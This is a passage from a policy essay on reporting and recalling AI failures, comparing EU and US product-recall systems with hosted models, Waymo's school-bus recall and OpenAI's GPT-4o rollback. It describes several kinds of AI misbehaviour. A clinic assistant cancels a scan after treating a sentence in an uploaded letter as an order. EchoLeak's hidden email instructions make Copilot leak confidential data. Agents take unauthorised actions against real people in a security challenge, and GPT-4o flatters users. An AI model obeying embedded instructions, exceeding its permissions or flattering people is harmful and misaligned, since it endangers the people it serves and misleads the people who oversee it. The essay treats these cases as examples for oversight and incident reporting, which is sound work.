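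None of the three collects enough in its mandatory fields for an engineer to reproduce a failure. The best solution is to ask for information in stages, as EU cybersecurity law already does. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an early warning, then general information with a first assessment, then a final report. For AI, the first notice could contain the time, product, conversation ID and a description of what happened. The settings, logs and test results could follow.

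In the template Sidhu and colleagues propose, reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did without guessing why. The authority gives the first report a number so that later ones can refer to it. The template defines the end of an incident as the day the system worked normally again. The Commission's form does not define the end, so one company might give the day it fixed the software and another the day the last patient recovered.

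### Reports that start with a person

Forms matter partly because so many reports start with someone who has no access to the logs. Chen and colleagues studied incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. They found that people, including Microsoft's engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in its generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services.

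The difference may be partly temporary, because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Microsoft may have closed some of the gap since 2024.

The figure also mostly reflects service and deployment failures rather than harmful behaviour. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the main problem was slow or failing service in 49.8% and a failed deployment in 35.7%. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter. Users often reported bad output themselves, so the human share is probably higher for these incidents than for outages, but the study does not give a separate figure.

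People's reports were also less likely to be false alarms than automated ones (6.6% against 11.0%). But engineers had to pass people's reports to a different team more often, because an automatic alert usually identifies the service that failed. Providers should therefore take users' complaints seriously, and add the technical details automatically when a user presses the report button.

### How long to keep the logs

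A provider can add those details only while it still has them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to approved customers under which the companies stored nothing by default.

Thirty days is short compared with the time it can take for harm to appear. The man with bromide poisoning took bromide for three months before he reached the hospital, so a provider with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the conversation that led him to it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and its report in the AI Incident Database. Chatbots are different, but public reports of their failures could easily take as long.

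There are good reasons to delete conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and often about other people who never agreed to it. A large store of such conversations is attractive to thieves. Sidhu and colleagues warn that even after names are removed, attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining details.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation requires. Developers would keep logs longer where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or financial decisions. The incident report would contain only a redacted version of the logs. This is a reasonable compromise, but the extension helps only if somebody reports the incident before the default period ends, so the most urgent part of a first notice is a request to keep the logs.

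Providers could also keep some records longer than others. A list of which model version, instructions and filters were running at what time contains almost no personal information, so a provider could keep it for years. If the provider had deleted the conversation itself, a user who had saved a copy could supply it. A deployer that requires the provider to store nothing should keep its own log, because otherwise no one may be able to establish what happened.

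### A bad report and a good one

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to answer patients' messages. The assistant can read letters and view, book and cancel appointments. A patient uploads a letter from another hospital and asks when her scan is. The assistant cancels the scan. A receptionist notices two days later and restores the booking in time. The clinic's manager writes to the company that sold the assistant:

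> Your assistant cancelled a patient's urgent scan for no reason. We have the latest version. We asked it the same question this morning and it worked, so the problem seems to come and go. This could have been very serious. Please fix it. We have attached a screenshot.

This report may be entirely accurate, but the company can do little with it. The current version may not be the one that cancelled the scan. The screenshot does not show the letter, and the manager did not include it when repeating the question. An engineer will probably ask the assistant about a scan, get the right answer and close the case.

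A useful report of the same failure would look like this:

> Initial report of a near miss, 5 November 2026
>
> - What happened: On 3 November at 14:12 (Central European Time), the assistant cancelled a patient's urgent scan when she had only asked for its date. A receptionist noticed on 5 November at 09:30 and restored the booking. The patient was not harmed.
> - Conversation: The ID is 7F3-2291. We have saved the original text and the letter she uploaded, and attach copies without her personal details.
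> - What the assistant read: The letter came from another hospital and ends with "Please cancel all earlier bookings", which was meant for that hospital's own staff.
> - System: Our settings page lists Booking assistant 4.2. We do not know which model it runs on or whether that has changed since.
> - Instructions: We attach our instructions to the assistant, last changed on 12 October. We cannot see yours.
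> - Permissions: The assistant could view, book and cancel appointments. It did not have to ask anyone before cancelling.
> - Settings and safeguards: We use your default randomness setting and do not know its value. The filter for suspicious text in documents was on.
> - Recurrence: We repeated the request on the test system with an invented patient. The assistant cancelled the scan in 6 of 40 attempts with the full letter and in 0 of 40 after we removed the letter's last line.
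> - Action taken: On 5 November at 10:15, we removed the assistant's permission to cancel.
> - Request: Please keep all logs of this conversation, tell us the model version and check whether other clinics have had the same problem.

The manager still does not know the cause, and says so where information is missing. But the test gives the company a strong lead. If the last line made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 78 chance that all six cancellations fell among the 40 attempts that included it. The company can now look for all three kinds of cause: a misleading letter, an agent that treated a sentence in a document as an order, and software that let it cancel without asking. It can also see why the clinic's own check would have found nothing, since even with the letter the assistant behaved correctly in 34 of 40 attempts.

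Someone at the clinic would need perhaps half a day to write this report, and many small deployers have neither a test system nor the time. A button that exports the conversation with the model version, settings and permissions would save them most of this work.

### Reports by outside researchers

Researchers often have the opposite problem. They can repeat a failure hundreds of times, but there may be no victim and no incident to report. In 2025, researchers told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but as Ezell and colleagues point out, the public notices don't explain how and why Copilot followed the hidden instructions, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fix addresses the cause or only that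 attack.

Longpre and colleagues made three proposals for such cases in 2025, before they built FLARE-AI. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of engagement. Providers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and give legal protection to the people who report them. A shared system would send each report to everyone affected.

Legal protection matters because finding a flaw often means doing what the terms of use forbid, such as trying to get round a safeguard. A researcher could lose an account or be sued for running the test that makes the report convincing. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to punish people who test in good faith and follow its rules, but this promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the test reaches.

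Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks and policies of 11 developers and counted eight with bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The true number may be lower, because they mention only a way to submit security flaws for Magic and NVIDIA. They mention explicit protection for researchers only at Cohere, although other companies may promise it elsewhere. Many bug bounties are designed for security flaws, so someone who finds that a chatbot recommends bromide may not know whether the finding qualifies.

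When one trick works on many models, the researcher should test each model separately, because the problem may be serious for one provider and rare for another. The report should list the version, date, number of attempts and number of failures for each model. FLARE-AI can then send the same form to all the providers. EU cybersecurity law has a similar tool, but only for authorities. A manufacturer reports once on ENISA's platform, which passes the notice to the national response teams wherever the product is available, but not to other manufacturers whose products may have the same flaw.

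Every additional recipient makes it more likely that a working attack leaks before the providers have fixed it. ENISA's platform lets authorities delay passing on a notice in exceptional circumstances because of this risk. For AI, researchers could send the full method only to providers whose models failed the test, and send the rest a short warning with an offer to test their models too. They should also set a publication date at the start so that the slowest provider doesn't delay disclosure to everyone else.

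## How rapid alerts and recalls work for physical products

The EU has run a rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products since 2003, first as RAPEX and now as Safety Gate. When a national authority acts against a dangerous product, it uses the system to tell the other member states, so that they can look for the product in their own shops. The AI Act routes reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI through the same system, so its record with physical products is relevant to AI.

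### A cargo bike with a breaking frame

Babboe is a Dutch maker of cargo bikes, which many families use to carry children. In February 2024 the Dutch product safety authority, the NVWA, ordered Babboe to stop all sales of its cargo bikes and to recall those with a serious safety risk. The order followed hundreds of reports of frames breaking during use, according to Pitane Blue, a transport news site. Babboe estimated that it would have to recall about 22,000 bikes, the law firm Leigh Day reports.

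Under today's rules, the manufacturer should start the process. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex) has applied since December 2024, ten months after the order against Babboe. A manufacturer that has reason to believe it has sold a dangerous product must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and notify the authorities of every member state where it sold the product. If a product causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, the manufacturer must also report the accident without undue delay to the country where it happened. Manufacturers submit both notices through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. According to guidance on sik.dk (2025), the website of Denmark's product safety authority, only companies and online marketplaces with a duty to notify may use this portal, and consumers have a separate one.

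An importer that believes it has sold a dangerous product must tell both the manufacturer and the authorities. If it learns only of an accident, it tells the manufacturer, which then notifies the authorities or instructs the importer to do so.

Babboe did not report the defective frames to the NVWA, which concluded that the company should have done so and had failed to investigate the fractures properly. According to road.cc, a cycling news site, Babboe knew about the faulty frames and told staff to "make up stories" for customers. The NVWA learned of the problem anyway, probably because riders notice when a frame breaks.

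When an authority suspects that a product is dangerous, it has to work out how serious the risk is, using the method in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024). It describes the shortest path from the defect to an injury, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities. The worse the injury, the less likely it has to be for the risk to count as serious.

| Harm | Typical consequence | Serious risk if the probability over the product's lifetime exceeds |
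|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | Death or severe loss of a limb | 1 in 10,000 |
| Severe | Hospital stay, with effects for more than six months | 1 in 1,000 |
| Moderate | Perhaps a hospital visit, with recovery within six months | 1 in 100 |
| Minor | First aid | Never serious, however likely |

Suppose one frame in 20 breaks during the life of the bike, the rider falls in half of those cases, and one fall in 10 causes a severe injury. The probability of a severe injury is 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/10, or 1 in 400, so the risk is serious. If only one frame in 100 breaks, the probability drops to 1 in 2,000 and the risk is one level lower. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the risk rating depends on knowing how often the product fails. Authorities can skip the calculation in some cases. For example, the Commission's rules presume a serious risk if the company has already recalled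 the product voluntarily, or if small parts come off a toy for children under three.

Once the authority or the company has taken a corrective measure against a serious risk, the authority has four working days to send an alert. The alert describes the defect, the known accidents and the measure, and identifies the product with photographs and, if available, a batch or serial number. Once the alert is complete, the Commission has four working days to check it and pass it on. Neither deadline covers the time between the first accident and the measure, which may well be the longest delay when a manufacturer keeps quiet, as Babboe did.

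The alert for the Babboe Mini (Safety Gate, 2024) states that the frame may break and the rider may fall. It records a compulsory recall from 29 February 2024. The alert for the electric City-E (Safety Gate, 2024) describes the same risk but relies on machinery law instead of general product safety law. The Mini's alert lists its country of origin as Mauritania, which is probably a clerical error, since the City-E's alert lists the Netherlands. The Commission checks alerts but accepts no liability for their accuracy.

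Countries that receive the alert search their own markets and report any action within four working days of taking it. A country that finds the product and takes no measure must explain why. Authorities must presume that a product is dangerous once another member state has decided that it is, so they don't have to prove the danger again. Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC, published a warning about hairline cracks in Babboe cargo bikes on 8 March 2024, eight days after the Dutch recall took effect. After an update in May, the CCPC's *Product Safety Information notice on various Babboe Cargo Bikes* (2024) covered 11 models. A different Irish authority was responsible for the electric ones.

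A withdrawal stops further sales, but a recall also has to reach the people who already own the product. Companies must directly contact every affected customer they can identify, using whatever customer data they hold. The notice must be headed "Product safety recall". Companies may not play down the danger in it with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by adding that nobody has reported an accident. Customers can normally choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund.

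NVWA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Babboe cargo bikes* (2024) describes how the recall worked. The authority reviewed the technical documents for every recalled model, after which Babboe could inspect the bikes. The company could repair some models but had to replace others. After the first inspection and any repairs, the NVWA no longer saw a serious risk, but it told owners to expect a second recall about six months later for minor faults. The ban on new sales was to last until Babboe could show that its bikes were safe.

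### A record number of alerts

Authorities sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 and the most since the system began, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, up 35%, or about 1.2 per alert in a system of 30 countries. Many products reach only a few of those countries, so the low ratio doesn't show that authorities ignored the alerts.

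Agence Europe's *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU* (2026) attributes the record to better use of the system and a growing number of items. The totals cannot show how much each contributed, and counts of AI incidents have the same problem.

The kind of hazard in these alerts matters more for AI than the number of alerts. Cosmetics made up 36% of alerts, and nearly eight in ten of those concerned BMCHA, a banned synthetic fragrance, so one chemical in one type of product accounts for more than a quarter of all alerts. Much of Safety Gate's success comes from hazards that, like this one, are unusually easy to confirm. A laboratory can test one bottle for BMCHA and expect the same result from the rest of the batch.

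Products can remain on sale after an alert. In 2025 the Commission's web crawler, which searches online shops for products already listed in Safety Gate, scanned over 1.6 million websites and found more than 20,800 such products still on offer.

### What Articles 19 and 20 require for AI

Article 73(8) of the AI Act gives the market surveillance authority seven days after a provider's report to take the appropriate measures provided for in Article 19 of the EU's general law on market surveillance. Article 73(11) requires authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident, in accordance with Article 20 of the same law. High-risk AI is therefore legally part of the product alert system, even when it is pure software.

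Under Article 19 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), authorities must have a product that presents a serious risk withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk, or else prohibit its sale. They must base their decision on a risk assessment that considers the nature of the hazard and how likely it is. The existence of a safer product is not a sufficient reason, so an authority could not ban an old AI system merely because its provider has released a safer one.

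Article 20 requires an authority that takes or plans a measure under Article 19 to notify the Commission immediately if the reasons for the measure or its effects extend beyond the authority's own country. The authority must also pass on any voluntary measures that a company reports for a product with a serious risk. The alert goes through Safety Gate and must identify the product, its origin and supply chain, the risk and the measure.

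In the earlier ambulance example, this could be the first warning that services in other countries receive. The provider's home authority and the Commission may know which countries use the same triage software, and authorities in those countries could check it within days.

The two laws, however, use different tests. A serious incident is harm that has already happened, while a serious risk is a judgement about how likely future harm is, which one death is not enough to establish. If the authority assesses the risk as lower than serious, Article 19 requires nothing, though Article 16 still lets the authority demand milder corrections such as warnings. The seven-day limit is probably best read as a deadline for deciding what to do, not as a requirement to recall the product.

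The seven-day deadline also conflicts with the company's right to be heard. Article 18 gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before the authority orders anything, unless the matter is too urgent. An authority can therefore issue an order in time only by using the urgency exception, after which it must hear the company and review the order promptly. Urgency should be easy to justify after a death, but it will be harder if a hiring system discriminated against applicants last year and the provider has since switched it off.

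The AI Act requires authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents "whether or not they have taken action", but Safety Gate has no suitable category for incidents on which an authority has done nothing. Its categories cover measures that an authority has taken or is considering, follow-ups from other countries and the Commission's own alerts. The Commission will need to add a category or receive these notifications elsewhere.

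No AI system is publicly known to have gone through this procedure, which is unsurprising because, under the more convincing reading, Article 73 does not bind any provider until December 2027. The public also sees only selected information from the alerts, and a toy or watch that contains AI could appear in them under a different law.

The closest precedent is the alert of 1 February 2019 about a children's smartwatch, the Enox Safe-KID-One. The watch sent its data unencrypted. Hunton's *EU recalls children's smartwatch over security concerns* and BBC News' *Children's smartwatch recalled over data fears* describe how an attacker could locate the child, talk to them or make the watch call another number. Enox called the decision excessive and appealed. The case shows that Safety Gate can handle a software hazard even when no part is broken. But every watch lacked encryption, and anyone with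 the right equipment could confirm this, so the fault was much easier to establish than an occasional bad answer from a chatbot.

EU legislators may still have time to make the rules fit AI better. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists a review of Regulation 2019/1020 as part of the planned European Product Act. In its *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, asks that any revision address the specific characteristics of AI. A good first step would be a separate procedure for incidents that have not led to measures.

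### Vehicle recalls and device reports in the United States

In the United States, carmakers must also report safety defects themselves, telling the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has one. They then have 60 days to write to the owners, whom they can find through state registration records. They repair the vehicles for free and send NHTSA quarterly figures on how many they have fixed. NHTSA collects complaints from drivers and can order a recall if the company refuses to start one.

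For medical devices, the FDA relies heavily on reports from manufacturers. They generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The limit is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. This system gives most of the work to the firms best able to explain a fault, but it also makes the FDA's knowledge of a device depend on the company that sells it.

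### How many products come back, and how many problems are reported

In 2015 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that an average of 25% of recalled vehicles never get repaired. Results for household goods are much worse. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission said in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The overall figure is higher because shops can easily remove unsold stock.

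The 6% figure understates the effect of recalls because it leaves out people who read about a dangerous toy and throw it away without contacting the company. The gap between cars and household goods is still too large for these uncounted cases to explain fully.

Many device problems have gone unreported or been reported late. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report, so the finding is better evidence about reporting without a legal duty than about reporting today. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) found that about 71% of manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022 reached the FDA within the 30-day limit, and about 9% took more than six months.

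Some kinds of event are almost always reported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that US aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed. Unlike most device problems, these collisions are both easy to recognise and likely to involve several groups of people who can report them.

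### What a successful recall depends on

Much of the difference in these results depends on whether the batch can be identified, the defect is stable, the owner can be traced and someone can verify the remedy.

CCPC's *Product safety information notice on Babboe cargo bikes* told customers to check the number on the frame to find out whether their bike was affected. EU manufacturers must mark their products with a type, batch or serial number, or an equivalent identifier. When an authority finds a dangerous product, it can ask the manufacturer which others came from the same batch or contain the same components. A company that cannot tell safe units from dangerous ones has to recall all of them or leave some of the dangerous ones in use.

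The defect also has to stay the same long enough for the authorities to act. A frame design that cracks in Rotterdam will crack in Dublin too, so the Irish authority could rely on the Dutch authority's finding. If the defect kept changing, countries would have little reason to presume that each other's findings are correct. The risk calculation also depends on a stable defect, because authorities have to estimate how likely a frame is to break by comparing the number broken with the number sold.

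Recalls of household goods most often fail because companies cannot find the owners. A car has a registered keeper, but a shop may not know who bought a toy for cash. The Consumer Product Safety Commission found much higher correction rates when companies could contact buyers directly. Price probably matters too, since a free car repair is worth an afternoon, but a refund on a cheap toy may not be worth a trip to the post office.

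An online marketplace usually has the buyer's address, and EU law requires it to use that address for recalls. But Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews (2026) that dangerous goods often arrive through Chinese marketplaces with nobody in the supply chain responsible in practice. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that EU authorities checked nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products in 2026, and that more than four in ten lacked required details. Of the marketplaces checked, 91% had registered with Safety Gate and named a contact for the authorities, up from 53% a year earlier.

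Finally, someone has to be able to check that the remedy works. EU authorities can ask a company for regular progress reports and decide when a corrective measure is complete. Babboe's planned second recall shows that one round of repairs may not fix every fault. But an inspector can test a repaired bike under load, and the result will be a good guide to other bikes with the same frame and repair.

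## Whether alerts and recalls work when the hazard is model behaviour

Product recalls usually fail because the remedy doesn't reach the owners, and about a quarter of recalled cars in the United States are never repaired. The provider of a hosted AI model can often correct it for every user within a day, which no carmaker can do, but the correction may not work. After changing a model, an engineer often can't tell whether the dangerous behaviour has gone or only become rarer, whereas a mechanic who has replaced a faulty brake knows that the brake is new.

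### The four conditions, applied to a model

An authority can identify a batch of AI software if the maker numbers every release. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet's software in December 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered the fifth-generation driving system from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Those dates identify the affected software as well as serial numbers identify physical products, because Waymo operates the cars and decides which software they run.

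A chatbot's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, and one model can be used in thousands of products, each with its own instructions and tools. The same model could be dangerous in an ambulance service's product and harmless in a hotel's. If an alert names only the model, the hotel may switch off a product that was never a risk. If it names only the ambulance product, another ambulance service that bought the same model through a different company won't know to check.

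Many behavioural defects are also intermittent. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It reports that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Someone who ran the challenge once would probably have seen nothing wrong. At that average rate, a tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. The models also differed widely, with one taking 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

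Under EU rules, authorities must presume a product dangerous once another member state has found it so. This presumption fits AI models poorly because their behaviour can differ between languages. A triage model that misranks callers in Dutch may rank them correctly in English, or do even worse.

Some faulty model behaviour is repeatable. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. Waymo said the software running on both cars had misjudged how the truck would move. When engineers can recreate the specific situation that causes a failure, they can test for it much as they would test a mechanical part.

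Providers have a clear advantage over manufacturers in delivering fixes, because users of a hosted model receive them without doing anything. Customers who have chosen to stay on an older, dated version are an exception, and published weights are a much bigger one. The provider can release corrected weights and ask download sites to remove the old ones, but it cannot delete private copies and often doesn't know who has them. Any filters on the provider's own servers also don't apply to copies run elsewhere.

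Changing a hosted model also does nothing for people who have already acted on its answers. A bike recall removes the hazard and warns the rider. If OpenAI had corrected ChatGPT's answer about bromide a month after the man in Seattle read it, he would have kept eating bromide for another two months. When people follow advice over time, a complete correction has to include finding and warning the users who received it, which the provider can do only if it still has the conversations.

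### The arithmetic of a rare failure

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. With 1,000 trials, the chance is about 1%. But if the chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, it gives the dangerous answer about 100 times a day.

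An authority that tries to reproduce a reported chatbot failure and gets good answers has learned very little. Failing to reproduce a fault is a sound reason to close a file on a kettle, but with a chatbot it should only lead the authority to check the logs.

Reports are hard to confirm mostly because testers don't know which situation to test, so having the original conversation makes a failure much easier to reproduce. Suppose the dangerous answer occurs only when a user uploads a certain kind of letter, which happens in one conversation in 15,000. The model then fails 15% of the time, the same rate at which the clinic's booking assistant cancelled a scan (6 of 40 attempts). The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but a tester who has the letter needs only 19 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

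Rare failures are also hard to assess under the EU's method for rating risks, because an authority has to decide what a chatbot's lifetime is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one in 100,000 conversations, that one in 20 users who get it act on it, and that one in five of those suffers a life-threatening injury. The probability of such an injury is then one in 10 million per conversation, or about one injury a day at 10 million conversations a day. The method uses the probability over the product's lifetime, and a threat to life counts as a serious risk above one in 10,000. A person who has 2,000 conversations with the chatbot faces a risk of about one in 5,000, which is serious. If an authority treated each conversation as a separate use of the product, it would conclude that the risk is not serious.

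Verifying a fix is harder than confirming the fault. If *n* trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For a model that used to fail once in 100,000 trials, 300,000 trials without a failure would show only that the new rate is probably lower than the old one. To show that the rate has fallen to a tenth, the provider needs 3 million trials without a failure. Even if the fix had cut the rate to exactly a tenth, the model would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in those 3 million trials.

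Knowing the trigger helps here too, but less. If the corrected assistant handles the letter properly 40 times out of 40, the fix almost certainly had some effect, because the old version would have done that in only about one in 700 such tests. The failure rate with that letter could still be as high as 7%. The test also does not cover letters with different wording, and a provider that trains its model on the reported example may fix that example and little else. The provider should therefore test many variants that its engineers did not use to make the fix.

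Live use gives a provider far more conversations in which to check a fix than any laboratory could, provided that someone can recognise the failures. If a model handles 10 million conversations a day and fails in about 100 of them, a filter that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and at most about one alert in 100 would be real. Staff could read a sample of the alerts from before and after the fix and compare the results. Relying on complaints would take longer. If one affected user in 1,000 complains, the provider would receive a complaint about every ten days, and there would be a one in 20 chance of a month without complaints even if the fix had done nothing.

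Authorities should treat a fix for a rare failure as provisional and ask for results from live use some weeks later. Such follow-up is fairly normal in medicine, where a drug's rarer side effects often emerge only after many people have taken it.

### What each corrective action leaves unfixed

Withdrawing an AI system isn't the only way to correct it, and usually it isn't the first thing a provider tries.

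| Corrective action | What it changes | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The text the model reads before each conversation | The model's underlying tendency, which can return in long conversations or when a user argues with it |
| Output filter | Answers that a separate program recognises as harmful | The same harm in other words or languages, and anything an agent does without writing a suspicious answer |
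| Rollback | The whole model, which the provider replaces with an earlier version | The earlier version's own faults, including any that the newer version had corrected |
| Retraining | The tendency itself | Rare cases missing from the training examples; it can also create new faults |
| Restricted access | Who may use the system, for what, and with which tools | The behaviour of the model for everyone who still has access |
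| Withdrawal | Everything, for a hosted model | Private copies of published weights, and the needs of people who relied on the system |

The actions differ most in how easily an outsider can verify them. An authority can check in minutes that a booking assistant no longer has permission to cancel appointments, and that restriction holds whatever the model writes. New instructions and retraining only change the probability of a failure, so the arithmetic above applies to any attempt to verify them. When a failure is both rare and dangerous, the best first step is usually to remove the tool or use that makes it dangerous, even though the model remains just as faulty.

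Restrictions burden the provider and its customers, so companies often prefer to change the software. After Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses in Austin, the school district wanted the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Anyone near a school at those times could have checked whether Waymo complied. According to Education Week (2026), the district was still asking for this restriction in January 2026.

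### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how quickly a provider can act. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company finished releasing an update to the model on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

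OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

In less than a week, OpenAI released a faulty product, discovered the fault and removed it from every ChatGPT account. By contrast, the Dutch authority was still telling Babboe owners to expect a second round of repairs months after the first. But OpenAI's fault was about as easy to find and fix as a behavioural hazard can be. The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so a huge number of users saw it in the first two days, and OpenAI could go back to a version it had replaced only days earlier. If the update had instead made the model give one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations,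 the weekend's complaints would probably not have revealed it.

The rollback did not fix the cause of the flattery. OpenAI thought an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery, and correcting that required changes to how it trained and tested later models. The earlier version had also flattered users to some extent, and restoring it could not undo any decision a user had made over the weekend with the model's encouragement.

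Rolling back a version also gets harder with time, because people come to rely on it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, for commercial rather than safety reasons. So many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Regulators who order the withdrawal of a popular model should expect similar objections, which are rare when household appliances are recalled.

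### Driverless cars and the school buses

Automated driving has the longest record of mandatory reports and recalls for software behaviour. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, under a standing order. The June 2025 version gives them five days to report the most serious crashes and lets them report many lesser ones monthly. A company must report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact, whether or not it caused the crash. This avoids the main weakness of the EU AI Act's Article 73, under which the provider first has to judge causation. A company can still leave things out of its report, as the robotaxi firm Cruise did in 2023.

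California also requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to report their collisions and mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage and held 75 driverless-car incidents over 128 months, with none in 57% of those months. The paper concluded that, even with statistical corrections for reporting delays, mileage and media attention, a model based on such data could not determine the risk without expert judgement.

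The federal order covers only crashes, and the best-documented behavioural hazard in driverless cars did not cause one. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving round such a bus. Much of the later evidence came from cameras on Austin's school buses, which record vehicles that fail to stop. A driverless car that passes a bus without touching anyone is a near miss, so Waymo did not have to report it under the order, and the authorities learned about it from other people's cameras.

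Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The formal recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so the share of vehicles repaired, which is how regulators normally judge recalls, was 100% from the start.

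The behaviour continued despite the recall. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November that had happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025.

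That doesn't prove the update failed. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has not made the total public, and nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars meet a stopped school bus. If the agency counted incidents until it opened the query, the period after the fix was about four times as long as the one between the first faulty release and the fix. Even if the update had halved the daily rate, about two-thirds of the incidents would have come after it. Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March, but a citation requires a police officer or a camera, so the lack of citations doesn't prove the update worked.

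One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These facts are preliminary and come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, which has not yet determined the probable cause.

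This incident would have looked the same as the earlier ones to a child at the kerb, but a better bus detector might not have prevented it, because the car had stopped and a person told it that the signals were off. The Waymo recall named a behaviour rather than a faulty part, such as a cracked frame. The same behaviour can have several causes, and the first fix may remove only one of them. According to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026), NHTSA's query will look for the causes of the later incidents and assess whether the remedy was adequate.

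The January incident also raises the question of what would count as success. Six vehicles passed that bus, one a Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo could be right that its cars now do better than people, even if they sometimes break the law near children. A recall of bicycle frames has an obvious target, since none should break. A recall for behaviour needs an explicit target rate, such as no more than one violation in a set number of encounters with a school bus, and the company has to report the encounters as well as the violations. Otherwise the company and the regulator can argue for years about whether the fix worked.

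The recall process still created a public record with a date, a described defect and a list of affected software, which is why NHTSA could later ask whether the remedy was adequate. Most chatbot providers face no comparable follow-up when they announce that they have fixed a problem.

### AI medical devices

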